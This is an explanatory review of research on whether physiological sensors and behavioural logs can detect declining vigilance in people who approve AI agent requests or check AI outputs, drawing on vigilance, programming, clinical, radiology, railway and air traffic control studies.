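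Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1 and 2% gives about −2.

Suppose the engineer reviews 100 bad requests and 100 harmless ones in each of four conditions.

| Her condition | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 84 | 16 | 2 |
| Bad and harmless requests look more alike to her | 50 | 16 | 1 |
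| She needs to be more suspicious before she refuses | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| She reads 60% of the requests and approves the rest unread | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |

Her catch rate falls to 50% in all three later conditions, but the remedies differ. Rest might help if she can no longer tell the difference. If she can tell as well as before but has become reluctant to refuse, the company would do better to make refusing easier. Rest wouldn't change her threshold for refusing if she is reluctant because every refusal leads to ten minutes of argument. The last condition looks like a mixture of the other two, although she judges the requests she does read as well as before.

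The number of harmless requests she refuses distinguishes these cases, and an ordinary approval log contains it. If she used to refuse a few harmless requests every day and now refuses none, either her threshold has moved or she has stopped reading. But her refusals would also drop if a better agent made fewer odd-looking requests, so the log alone can't show why they dropped.

### What EEG shows as people stop noticing

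In their 2008 paper "Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful", Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for rare events draws continuously on a limited supply of attention. According to this resource theory, as the supply runs down, the watcher becomes less able to distinguish targets from everything else, so d′ falls.

Some researchers instead blame weakening control over where attention goes, and others blame lapses. Matthews, Kustubayeva and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Individual differences in brain attention networks* that "resources" are also hard to define precisely. This makes it hard to say what a sensor for them should measure.

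Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews (2012), in *Diagnostic Monitoring Of Vigilance Decrement Using EEG Workload Indices*, tested several EEG measures of workload as signs of declining vigilance. In the study, 92 students watched a display like an air traffic controller's for 40 minutes and responded when two aircraft were on a collision course. Each image appeared for 80 ms, and only 10 of the 400 images in each ten-minute block were targets. For half the students, the word "LOOK" usually warned that a target was about to appear. Students without this help rated their workload higher (5.7 out of 10, compared with 4.9), which supports the view that unaided watching takes effort.

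Detections fell over the 40 minutes in both groups, while the false alarm rate didn't change significantly. This fits a loss of sensitivity better than a stricter threshold, which would have reduced false alarms too.

Of the EEG measures, power in the lower part of the alpha band (8 to 10.9 hertz) tracked the decline in detections best. It rose as detections fell, and it was higher in the group without warnings, which made fewer detections. The fuller report, *Use of EEG Workload Indices for Diagnostic Monitoring of Vigilance Decrement* (Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews, 2014), calls it the best index for this task.

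Kamzanova and colleagues found that the ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha fell as the students' resources ran down, and that it was higher when performance was better. They had expected it to climb, because earlier research had found that it rises on demanding tasks. Burelli and colleagues used this same ratio as their main measure of mental load. On the kind of task the students did, an alarm set to go off at a high ratio would tend to interrupt people who were doing well.

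Kamzanova and colleagues suggest that the ratio means something different when a task relies heavily on working memory, as the earlier tasks did. Reviewing a long script relies on working memory, unlike glancing at a routine prompt, so the same ratio might call for opposite responses within one afternoon.

The alpha result is encouraging but limited. Average alpha rose as average detections fell over four ten-minute blocks, but elapsed time would also have predicted the decline in detections. The difference between the two groups is better evidence because elapsed time can't explain it. Neither comparison shows that alpha could predict which aircraft a student would miss.

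### The case for watching effort

The best argument for body signals is that steady performance can hide a problem. People who are tired or overloaded often keep their error rate steady by trying harder, which leaves them with less in reserve. Matuz and colleagues' students, for example, tired without any fall in their combined score for speed and accuracy. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, point out that in safety-critical work, visible mistakes may come only after the demands have built up for some time. A sensor that could detect the extra effort would give a warning that the approval log couldn't.

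Researchers often detect hidden effort with a second task. For example, while a driver steers, the experimenter measures how quickly she responds to an occasional light. Her steering may stay steady while her responses get slower, which suggests she has less capacity to spare. Ideally, a body signal would provide the same information without the extra task.

The argument works only if signs of effort rise while performance is still good and errors follow. The vigilance evidence offers little support for this pattern. In the 40-minute watch, the theta/alpha ratio fell along with detections instead of rising before they declined, and frontal theta showed no steady trend. Kamzanova and colleagues mention another 40-minute experiment in which frontal theta rose over time, as the effort account predicts, so the question remains open.

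Even if effort does rise first, a high reading could mean either that the engineer is about to fail or that she is preventing failure. In the three watches, people who reported more effort detected more, so a monitor would also need to show how long she could keep up that effort.

### Predicting lapses before they happen

Some brain signals change seconds before a miss. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which alpha power over the right parietal area was elevated up to 20 seconds before people made an error. In another experiment, using a version of Mackworth's clock-watching task, alpha rose about ten seconds before a missed target. The brain's response to events on the screen also weakened before misses. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* links higher alpha to self-reported mind wandering.

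These findings suggest that the useful warning sign is drifting attention, which is nearly the opposite of extra effort. Ten or twenty seconds of warning would often be enough, because many approvals take less than that.

The warning is less useful the more often alpha is high when nothing goes wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer misses 20% of bad requests, and that her alpha is high before 60% of her misses and 30% of her catches. The monitor would then flag 36% of all requests, and a second reviewer who rechecked those would see 60% of the bad requests she had missed. Rechecking the same number at random would cover only 36% of them, but even with the monitor, the second reviewer would never see the other 40%. Researchers would have to measure the real percentages on review work.

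*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) comes closer to predicting individual misses. People watched moving objects while researchers tried to read an object's distance from their brain activity. The distance was harder to read when the person went on to miss the object. The method could predict a miss about 80 ms after the object appeared, more than a second before the time of the response. The decision threshold also worked for a participant when it was set using only other participants' data. In principle, a computer could use that second to hold back an approval. But the method reads one known property of a simple object, and no one knows in advance which property of an agent's request will matter.

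Drowsiness is a somewhat separate case. *Developing an EEG-based on-line closed-loop lapse detection and mitigation system* reports that theta, alpha and beta power were higher before drowsy drivers failed to respond to a drifting car. The pattern was almost identical whether or not a warning sound then roused them, so these signals could show that a driver was drowsy but not whether a warning would help. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering* reports that alpha power fell after warnings that worked and stayed high after those that didn't. A monitor might therefore be more useful for checking whether a reviewer has woken than for deciding when to wake her.

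Lack of sleep also changes what the signals mean. Earlier research had found that bursts of alpha increase when attention wanders but become less frequent the longer people stay awake, while bursts of theta increase with both time awake and concentration. Snipes, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, studied 18 young adults when rested and again after 20 hours awake. As their title indicates, the link between these rhythms and performance differed between the two states. An alarm threshold set using data from a rested engineer could therefore be wrong the morning after a night on call.

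Other researchers have tried to predict who will do badly over a whole session. In *Task engagement, cerebral blood flow velocity, and diagnostic monitoring for sustained attention* (Matthews, Warm and colleagues, 2010), people did a demanding six-minute set of tests, then a 36-minute task requiring sustained attention. According to Kamzanova and colleagues, self-reported engagement and blood flow in the brain each helped to predict performance on the longer task. A company could use such a test to decide who should review that afternoon, but it would not predict which requests the chosen reviewer would miss. The engagement questionnaire is also much easier to administer than the ultrasound used to measure blood flow.

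Judging decline in individuals is harder. Matthews, Kustubayeva and colleagues analysed data from 102 people who spent 70 minutes reporting which way an arrow pointed, sometimes after a cue that it was about to appear. Over the session, responses slowed by 28 ms without a cue and 14 ms with one, so the benefit of the cue grew. That benefit is the standard measure of alertness, and by that measure people had become more alert. But an early brain response to the stimuli shrank about twice as much with the cue as without it, which suggests that they had become less alert. The researchers advise caution about using either kind of measure to judge a particular person.

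Response times are a simpler source of evidence than body sensors. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews experiments in which patterns in response times preceded both errors and reports of mind-wandering. Some of those experiments used the patterns to detect poor attention as it happened. The software that shows the engineer her prompts can already record how long she takes over each one. Her times will vary more than those in a repetitive laboratory task because the requests vary, but a two-second approval of a 200-line script would look suspicious even without EEG data.

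Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, found that a combination of sensors and background information predicted vigilance best. In his healthcare studies, which included an ECG-reading task, the useful predictors included sleep and the surroundings as well as heart rate, skin signals and eye movements. In his driving study, continuous records of how people drove could replace the heart and skin sensors. Reading ECGs is much closer to approving AI outputs than watching for aircraft is. However, his healthcare models predicted how quickly people responded, and people who read ECGs slowly may be doing so out of care.

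### Predicting whether someone knows what is going on

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Researchers usually divide it into perceiving the important facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. It is closer to what a reviewer needs than low workload is, because an engineer who knows what a script does and where it will send its output has a good chance of noticing if the script is bad, however tired she feels.

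Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to predict situation awareness directly. Their 31 participants did a 24-minute version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery while wearing six kinds of sensor. The simulation stopped 12 times, the screen went blank, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pump was on, a tank's fuel level was rising, or the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

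The measure of success was Q², the share of the variation in withheld scores that a model accounts for. A model with a Q² of 0 does no better than guessing the average every time. For the total score, a single model using all six sensors reached 0.36, and combining separate predictions from each sensor reached 0.41. Combining only the EEG and eye-tracking predictions did best, at 0.48. Understanding was the hardest part to predict, with 0.00 for the single model and 0.29 for the combined predictions from all six sensors. None of 50 models trained on randomly shuffled scores did as well as the models trained on the real scores.

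These results probably overstate how well the models would predict a new operator's awareness. Every participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so the models could learn lasting differences between people. To reduce noise, the researchers also averaged each awareness score with those from the pauses before and after it. A withheld score therefore shared some of its answers with scores in the training data, a form of the leakage that inflates workload accuracies. Shuffling the scores also breaks this connection, so the comparison with shuffled models doesn't rule out leakage. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate enough yet to guide interventions during real work.

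Xiao and colleagues compared groups of people doing a screen-monitoring task but did not make predictions. Among the 30 participants, those who rated their own awareness higher differed from the rest in their rapid eye movements by about 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. Participants who reported more workload understood the situation less accurately, made larger errors in projecting what would happen next, and had less frontal theta, although theta usually rises with workload. With so few people and many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance, and Xiao and colleagues describe the signals only as candidates for further testing.

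A similar monitor for sign-off would have to be trained on an engineer's answers to questions about real requests, such as which files a script changes or whether it contacts an outside server. Those answers would themselves be fairly direct evidence of whether she had read the request. A company could ask such questions occasionally without putting sensors on her, though each one would interrupt her work.

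## Experiments with sensors on people who check AI output

Some researchers have recorded body signals from people working with AI output. Most measured how hard people worked or whether they trusted the AI, and only a few counted how many of its errors people caught. The most direct test is in *Looks Fine to Me*. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish people who caught a hidden fault from people who missed it, but the time they spent on the task did.

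### Planted faults in an agent's code

Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one Python function, which the participant could read, edit, run on examples or question the agent about before submitting it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was visibly wrong, because it failed an automatic check and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two the code had a silent fault, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

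One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, and the faulty version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, a catch rate of 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The catch rate varied by fault, from 1 in 12 for the hardest to 9 in 12 for the missing refunds, and by skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers.

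The 39% leaves out four cases in which people recognised the fault but failed to repair it. A reviewer who only had to approve or refuse could have stopped those too, which would raise the catch rate to 45%.

Participants did something beyond running the automatic check in all but six of the 71 attempts, so at least 37 of the 43 misses followed some extra effort. Often the effort was too general to help, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases a participant's own test exposed the fault, but the participant didn't realise what the result meant. A body sensor probably couldn't distinguish people who missed the fault despite extra checking from those who caught it, since both were awake, busy and trying.

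### What separated caught faults from missed ones

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and pulse, and a Garmin watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing. The computer logged typing and cursor movements. In the table, a fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, and a saccade is the jump to the next.

| Measure | Fault resolved | Fault missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
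| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 |
| Average size of saccade | 7.1° | 8.4° |
| Heart and breathing, from the watch | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. The watch's measures did not reliably distinguish caught faults from missed ones, nor did they distinguish between correct, silently faulty and visibly failing code. They showed arousal falling gradually over the session, which Dissanayake and colleagues attribute to people settling in. Meanwhile, the catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, probably in part because participants saw their first results in between. An alarm that treated falling arousal as a sign of fading attention would have gone off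 while participants were getting better at catching faults.

Sixteen participants caught one silent fault and missed the other, so their gaze can be compared across the two tasks. In this comparison, the number and size of saccades no longer differed reliably, and the difference in fixations reversed, with 7.4 more per minute on the task where they caught the fault. The pattern in the table therefore partly reflects which participants were good checkers. A company that set one threshold for everyone could flag people for the way they normally move their eyes.

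Time on task was much more clearly associated with resolving the fault than fixation rate was. In a model that adjusted for the round, the position of the task and repeated measurements of the same person, longer duration had an odds ratio of 5.32 for resolving the fault, with a 95% credible interval of 2.50 to 11.35. The ratio for fixation rate was 1.67, with an interval of 0.87 to 3.22, which includes no effect. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of success, so starting from the average catch rate of 39%, a ratio of 5.32 would raise the rate to about 78%, and a ratio of 1.67 would raise it to about 52%.

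Time without typing also distinguished the two outcomes, by 1.29 standard deviations, while typing speed and cursor movement did not. This makes sense if people stop typing to read and think. A company that took constant activity as a sign of diligence would therefore have the relationship backwards.

Recent experience with the agent may also matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people contributed to the second figure, but it fits the idea that a single success can make people relax. If so, the company could predict part of the danger from the agent's record, without a sensor.

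### Finding a fault also takes time

Participants who found a fault spent longer on the task partly because they then had to repair it and test the repair. Suppose two engineers each read the agent's code for five minutes. One notices nothing and hands it over. The other spots the fault at the end of the fifth minute and spends another five fixing it. Their total times of 5 and 10 minutes perfectly distinguish the engineer who missed the fault from the one who found it, although both checked for equally long. The real averages, 5.8 minutes for misses and 10.8 for catches, could have arisen in much the same way.

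This is probably not the whole explanation. Participants also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the fault, though they may have been judging by the result. The share of time without typing is harder to explain this way, because repairs usually involve typing, but asking the agent for a repair and waiting for it also adds to that time. A cleaner measure would be how long people spent checking before they first showed signs of noticing the fault. The problem is smaller with a simple approval prompt, since refusing takes one click.

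Review time also means little without knowing the task. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task with the lowest catch rate and 6.1 minutes on the one with the highest. A rule that treated any review under seven minutes as suspect would have cast doubt on the task people checked best. The engineer's company would do better to compare her time on a request with her usual time on similar requests.

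How people spend their review time may also be informative. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in a language model's answers and compared how people behaved when they relied on it too much and when they didn't. The more careful people tended to read the task closely at the start and work more independently once they had verified an answer, while the others kept going back to the model's answers throughout. Software can log all of this without sensors on the reviewer's body.

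### How much the null result rules out

The watch's measures failed, so the heart and breathing averages probably don't separate catches from misses as clearly as typing does, but a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. If the 71 tasks were independent, a comparison of 28 catches with 43 misses would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A difference of that size would classify about 63% of tasks correctly if catches and misses were equally common.

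Dissanayake and colleagues also did not record EEG or skin conductance, so their result does not apply to either. They averaged each measure over a whole task, which would hide a brief reaction to a suspicious line. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest using models of particular events, fitted to each person.

The experiment's biggest gap is fatigue. It made no attempt to tire the participants, who did six short tasks rather than 200 approvals in an afternoon, so it can't show whether a watch would detect that the engineer's catch rate had fallen by five o'clock. Motivation was also lower than it might be at work, as at least one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

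The experiment's result does count against the more ambitious idea that a pulse reading can show whether someone has properly evaluated a particular piece of work. Participants in an ordinary working state missed most of the faults because they ran the wrong test or misread the right one. A better sensor might reveal more about their effort, but it wouldn't show whether a test was useful.

Researchers can't fill the gap just by running longer sessions, because an experiment may not produce the state they want to study. In Martinez Montes, Grassi and colleagues (2025), *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress*, ten student programmers wore EEG and skin sensors and worked under a tighter time limit meant to stress them. The questionnaires showed no stress, and the only body measure that differed was the number of brief skin responses. Researchers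 studying tired reviewers would need to establish that the reviewers were tired before drawing any conclusions about the sensors.

### Clinicians who check AI advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive-care physicians, who did much better than the programmers. They worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended. For two of the patients, at least one of these doses was extremely high or low. The researchers asked whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses, which is very close to asking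 for a sign-off.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. Some of the high catch rate therefore came from a readiness to refuse, which would block many safe recommendations if nearly all were safe. The paper's summary gives a more favorable comparison, 92% against 29%, but the 92% includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion and the 29% doesn't. Physicians also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations.

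The 83% isn't typical of clinicians, because an extreme dose is a fairly conspicuous error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sensor-free experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A wrong category on a scan that is hard to judge is much harder to notice than an extreme dose.

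Eye-tracking glasses worked for only half of the physicians. Those 19 looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations compared with 700. But they did not look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. Eye-based estimates of mental load were not significantly linked to scenario difficulty.

The extra looking at unsafe advice shows that strange doses drew attention. It doesn't show that physicians who looked longer caught more, because the reported comparison is only between unsafe and safe advice. There were probably too few misses to compare with catches. The 19 physicians saw 38 unsafe recommendations in total, and at the overall catch rate they would have missed only six or seven.

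*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test, and analyses the same 19 physicians. It found no strong link between how far the AI's advice moved a physician's prescription and either the number of fixations or the blink rate. Physicians blinked about twice as often when they looked at the AI's display (23.7 blinks a minute) as when they looked at the chart, monitor and mannequin (12.0). They may have read the display with less concentration, or it may only have been easier to read. Either way, a system that monitored reviewers' blinks would have to account for what they were looking at.

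Wider gaze coverage of an image is not a dependable sign of better checking. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspicious spots, supposedly drawn by an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity. At least two weeks later, they read the same images without boxes. When boxes correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per image than without them, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. In an earlier mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, readers with AI support covered less of the image but were more accurate.

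One of the three radiologists relied heavily on the boxes. On 12 images where the AI had missed the lesion, this radiologist was right 8 times without the AI display and twice with it. On 12 healthy images with a false box, the score fell from 7 to 2. The other two radiologists' scores changed by no more than two images in either group.

The eye-tracking data seem to explain why. On images with correct boxes, the radiologist who relied on them took a median of 5 seconds, with a gaze that covered about half of the lungs. The others took 13 to 15 seconds and covered about three-quarters or more. Without the boxes, the same radiologist was just as quick but found 79% of all lesions, more than either colleague, though with more false alarms. A quick look was apparently enough to find lesions when there were no boxes to rely on. A hospital that used reading time or gaze coverage to test vigilance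 would have given this radiologist a poor score in both conditions, although reliance on the AI was a problem only when the boxes were shown.

### Experiments that measured effort

In the largest body-sensor experiment on programming with AI, Burelli and colleagues had 60 computer science students write two Java programs in 20 minutes each, one with ChatGPT and one without. They scored the finished code but did not measure whether students caught planted faults. The students' theta/alpha ratio was lower when they had the AI, but AI use and task order together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratio. When the researchers analysed the two tasks separately, the ratio differed only in the first. In the second, students with the AI blinked more. Skin and heart signals, available for 34 students, did not differ between the two conditions.

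The researchers interpret the EEG and blink results as lower engagement, which they attribute to the AI doing part of the work. That is plausible, but the results don't show that students checked less. Students may have saved effort on writing code and spent some of it on reading the AI's code, and an average over the whole task combines both activities.

The link between body signals and code quality changed when students had the AI. In the first minutes of a task, a higher skin conductance level went with better code among students working alone, but not among those with the AI. Halfway through, more blinking went with better code when students worked alone and with worse code when they had the AI. A monitor trained on programming without AI could therefore be wrong about an engineer who supervises an agent. These results need repeating, since the researchers tested ten measures at three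 stages and corrected for multiple comparisons only within small groups of tests.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found signs that AI help increases load. Twenty students read short Java programs, with or without the chatbot Gemini, while a small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every three to five seconds. They had to press a button at each buzz, a second task that can reveal hidden effort. With the AI, the students responded to the buzzes 11.2% more slowly, even excluding the moments when they were typing. They were still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, without the AI. Yet the students' workload ratings didn't change, and they understood the code no better, although scores were so high in both conditions that they had little room to improve.

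These results conflict with the EEG results less than they seem to. An AI that writes code does a large part of a programmer's work, but AI explanations give someone who only has to understand code a second text to read and compare with the code. Review is more like reading code than writing it, so I would not expect AI explanations to reduce a reviewer's workload.

 The burden may well grow with every extra page of explanation.

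Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025, *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*) had 20 people use the AI assistant Copilot in Microsoft Word to answer reading questions, plan events, write poems and reflect on a favourite film or album. Participants rated their workload lower with the AI on some tasks, including the poems. Neither blood oxygen in the front of the brain nor the heart and skin signals from a wristband changed when they used it. Each device gave usable data for only about 14 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

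Questionnaires can reach far more people than sensor experiments can. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* lists a trial of AI tools that draft clinical notes, with 238 physicians, in which those who had the tools reported a lower task load. This doesn't show whether they checked the drafts properly before signing off, because the load may have fallen either because they had less to write or because they approved the drafts without reading them closely.

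### Experiments that measured trust

Trust in an AI is a person's willingness to rely on its recommendations. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) tested whether trust could be predicted seconds before a decision. Sixty people used a health app about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and chose between recommendations from an AI and from a human, while a camera filmed their faces and a sensor recorded skin conductance. The combined classifier was 83% accurate with data from three to six seconds before the choice and 75% accurate with data from the last three seconds.

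The test set had only 12 decisions, so these figures amount to 10 and 9 correct answers. A program that always guessed "AI" would have got 8 right, because 8 of the 12 people had chosen the AI. The face video alone also gave 10 correct answers in the earlier period, so adding the skin sensor did not improve accuracy there.

Even a much better classifier would be of limited use for sign-off, because it predicts whether the engineer will approve a request, and her click records that anyway. Her company needs to know whether she is right to approve it, which the classifier doesn't show.

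Surprise may be more useful to measure. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) recorded EEG and pupil size while people used a music recommender. Both signals were related to the system's accuracy, how much reward people expected, and the prediction error, which is the gap between expected and actual reward. If the engineer's pupils widened at an odd line in a script and she approved it anyway, the request might deserve a second look. The music experiment can't show whether this would work, because a disliked song isn't a fault the listener has to catch. Measuring surprise would also miss the faults that people in *Looks Fine to Me* overlooked with full confidence, if nothing about the code surprised them.

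## Field studies of operators wearing sensors at work

Few researchers have put sensors on people doing a real job, and most studies that sound like field trials took place in simulators. In a real workplace, vibration, glare and bad connections can spoil a recording that would have been clean in a laboratory. The most informative real-world test, on a German railway line, included only six drivers. Drowsiness warnings are much more widely used, since every newly registered car in the EU must have one. But they are designed to detect drivers who are close to falling asleep, which is easier than detecting that a reviewer is awake but barely reading.

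### Train drivers in a simulator and on a real line

When software controls a train's speed, the driver mostly watches and rarely needs to step in, which is rather like approving AI outputs. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested which sensors might detect fatigue in such drivers. Fourteen professional drivers used a simulator, and another six drove a real train in Saxony with no other traffic on the line. Everyone drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on an n-back task with spoken numbers, and then drove for another 15 minutes. During both drives, they had to sound the horn when they saw an orange target beside the track.

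The table shows averages for the first and second drives and, in brackets, the number of drivers with usable data. Heart rate variability, breathing and blinks are in standard deviations from each driver's own average.

| Measure | Expected change | Simulator | Real line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 9) | Up | 3.21 → 5.50 (14) | 2.17 → 3.33 (6) |
| Heart rate variability (RMSSD) | Up | −0.35 → 0.32 (10) | −0.31 → 0.32 (5) |
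| Breathing rate | Down | 0.09 → −0.08 (10) | 0.13 → −0.11 (6) |
| Frontal theta | Up | 5.87 → 5.81 (14) | 6.77 → 5.37 (6) |
| Parietal alpha | Up | 5.06 → 4.97 (14) | 2.49 → 2.36 (6) |
| Brief skin responses | Down | 40.6 → 41.4 (10) | 46.2 → 58.6 (5) |
| Blink duration | Up | −0.44 → −0.44 (9) | −0.70 → −0.70 (3) |
| Seconds to sound the horn | Up | 4.51 → 3.68 (13) | 11.65 → 3.46 (3) |

In both settings, drivers felt sleepier on the second drive, their heart rate variability rose and their breathing slowed. The EEG, skin and blink measures showed no clear sign of fatigue, and some changed in the opposite direction from that expected. None of the paired tests was significant.

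On the real line, no result could have been statistically significant. Bosch and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of people's changes and gives the probability that chance alone would produce such a lopsided pattern. If all n drivers change in the same direction, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 0.031 for six drivers and 0.063 for five, the number with usable heart data. The researchers also corrected for running several tests, so even six drivers changing in the same direction would not have reached significance. In the simulator, ten drivers could have produced a p-value as low as 0.002. The lack of a significant result there is weak evidence against the signals, or at least against the idea that nearly everyone's body responds in the same way.

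Slow breathing can itself raise heart rate variability, so the two signals aren't independent. This weakens Bosch and colleagues' argument that two independent signals moving as predicted in two settings strengthen the case for both. Their study also had no comparison group that rested for the hour. A driver who has just put on five unfamiliar sensors may be tense on the first drive and calmer on the second, which would change heart activity and breathing in the same way as fatigue. Several measures of heart rate variability also rose in the people who watched a documentary in Matuz and colleagues' study.

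The change in breathing was also small. If a driver's breathing varies as much within a drive as over the whole session, a monitor that sorted single simulator readings into "before" and "after" would be right about 53% of the time.

The failure of the other signals also proves little. On the sleepiness scale, 3 means "alert" and 4 "rather alert", so the drivers on the real line were hardly tired when they set off again. The n-back task also causes active fatigue, whereas watching an automated train causes passive fatigue, and Bosch and colleagues suggest that the two may produce different body signals. Their recommendation to concentrate on heart rate variability and breathing is a reasonable guide to what to test next in a larger group, but it is too early to base a monitor on it.

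### Dead-man devices

Railways have long used a simpler check that the driver is awake. The driver must keep operating a dead-man pedal or handle, or respond to periodic reminders. Bosch and colleagues cite decades of research showing that drivers learn to do this automatically and keep responding correctly even as their vigilance and grasp of the situation decline.

An approve button can come to work the same way. By the 150th harmless request, the engineer's click may show only that she is at her desk. If an extra prompt asked whether she was still paying attention, she would soon click that automatically too. A response is better evidence of attention if she has to read the request to give it, for example by naming the server that a script contacts.

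The simulator results fit this account but don't establish it. Drivers felt sleepier on the second drive but missed about as many reminders as on the first. Bosch and colleagues take this as a sign that practised responses can hide a change in the driver's state. But the drivers also spotted the orange targets sooner on the second drive. Practice probably explains some of that, and some drivers may have tried harder because they felt tired. The experiment didn't show any driver operating the handle properly while failing to see what was on the track. The older rail research gives a stronger reason to distrust simple responses.

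Body signals avoid this problem because a driver doesn't produce a heartbeat in order to pass a check. A check based on body signals is therefore harder to pass by habit, but that doesn't make the signals a measure of attention.

### Lost data and uncomfortable sensors

Of the six drivers on the real line, three had no usable blink data and one had no usable heart data. Vibration from the train broke USB connections, several fast sensors transmitting at once overloaded the Bluetooth link, and the eye tracker and cameras produced data at very high rates. An office doesn't vibrate like a train, but data problems also occurred in the simulator, where four of the 14 drivers had no usable heart, breathing or skin data and five had no blink data.

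Gaps like these are harder to deal with in sign-off than in research. If the engineer's chest strap loses its connection from 3:20 to 3:50, her company must decide how to treat the approvals she gave during that time. It could treat them as normal, but then the monitor offers no protection when it fails. Or it could have another engineer recheck them all, which would take half an hour.

Drivers rated the sensors' comfort from 1 to 5 at the end of the session. The skin sensor averaged 4.25, the breathing belt 4.20 and the eye-tracking glasses 3.55. Bosch and colleagues note that the comfortable belt was also one of the more promising sensors, but the skin sensor was rated slightly more comfortable and detected nothing useful. These ratings come from volunteers after about two hours, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would tolerate a belt on every shift.

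Even a perfect recording from a real job can be hard to interpret, because body signals can also change with the task. Bosch and colleagues describe an earlier study by Song and colleagues, who recorded locomotive engineers on actual journeys. Skin responses increased on sections where the engineers had to move more, and heart rate and beta waves rose around stops and tunnels. To tell whether an engineer was tiring, a monitor would have to compare each tunnel with earlier tunnels, and a monitor for AI review would need similar comparisons between requests.

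### Air traffic control in simulation

An air traffic controller, like a reviewer, watches a screen for the few items that need action. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, measured controllers' workload and used the measurement to change their display. They tested this in a realistic simulation with 12 students finishing their training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

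Nine electrodes recorded frontal theta and parietal alpha. The researchers calibrated a classifier for each student on three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. It distinguished the two with 75% accuracy on average. When its output, averaged over 30 seconds, passed the student's threshold, the display hid all but the critical alerts, removed aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more conspicuous.

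Each student worked through one 15-minute scenario with this system and a similar one without it. The aids came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part. In the hard part, the EEG workload index was lower with the system. Students were also faster at routine actions such as handing an aircraft to the next sector. Their own workload ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.068). The significant p-values were all between 0.03 and 0.045, with no correction for the seven tests.

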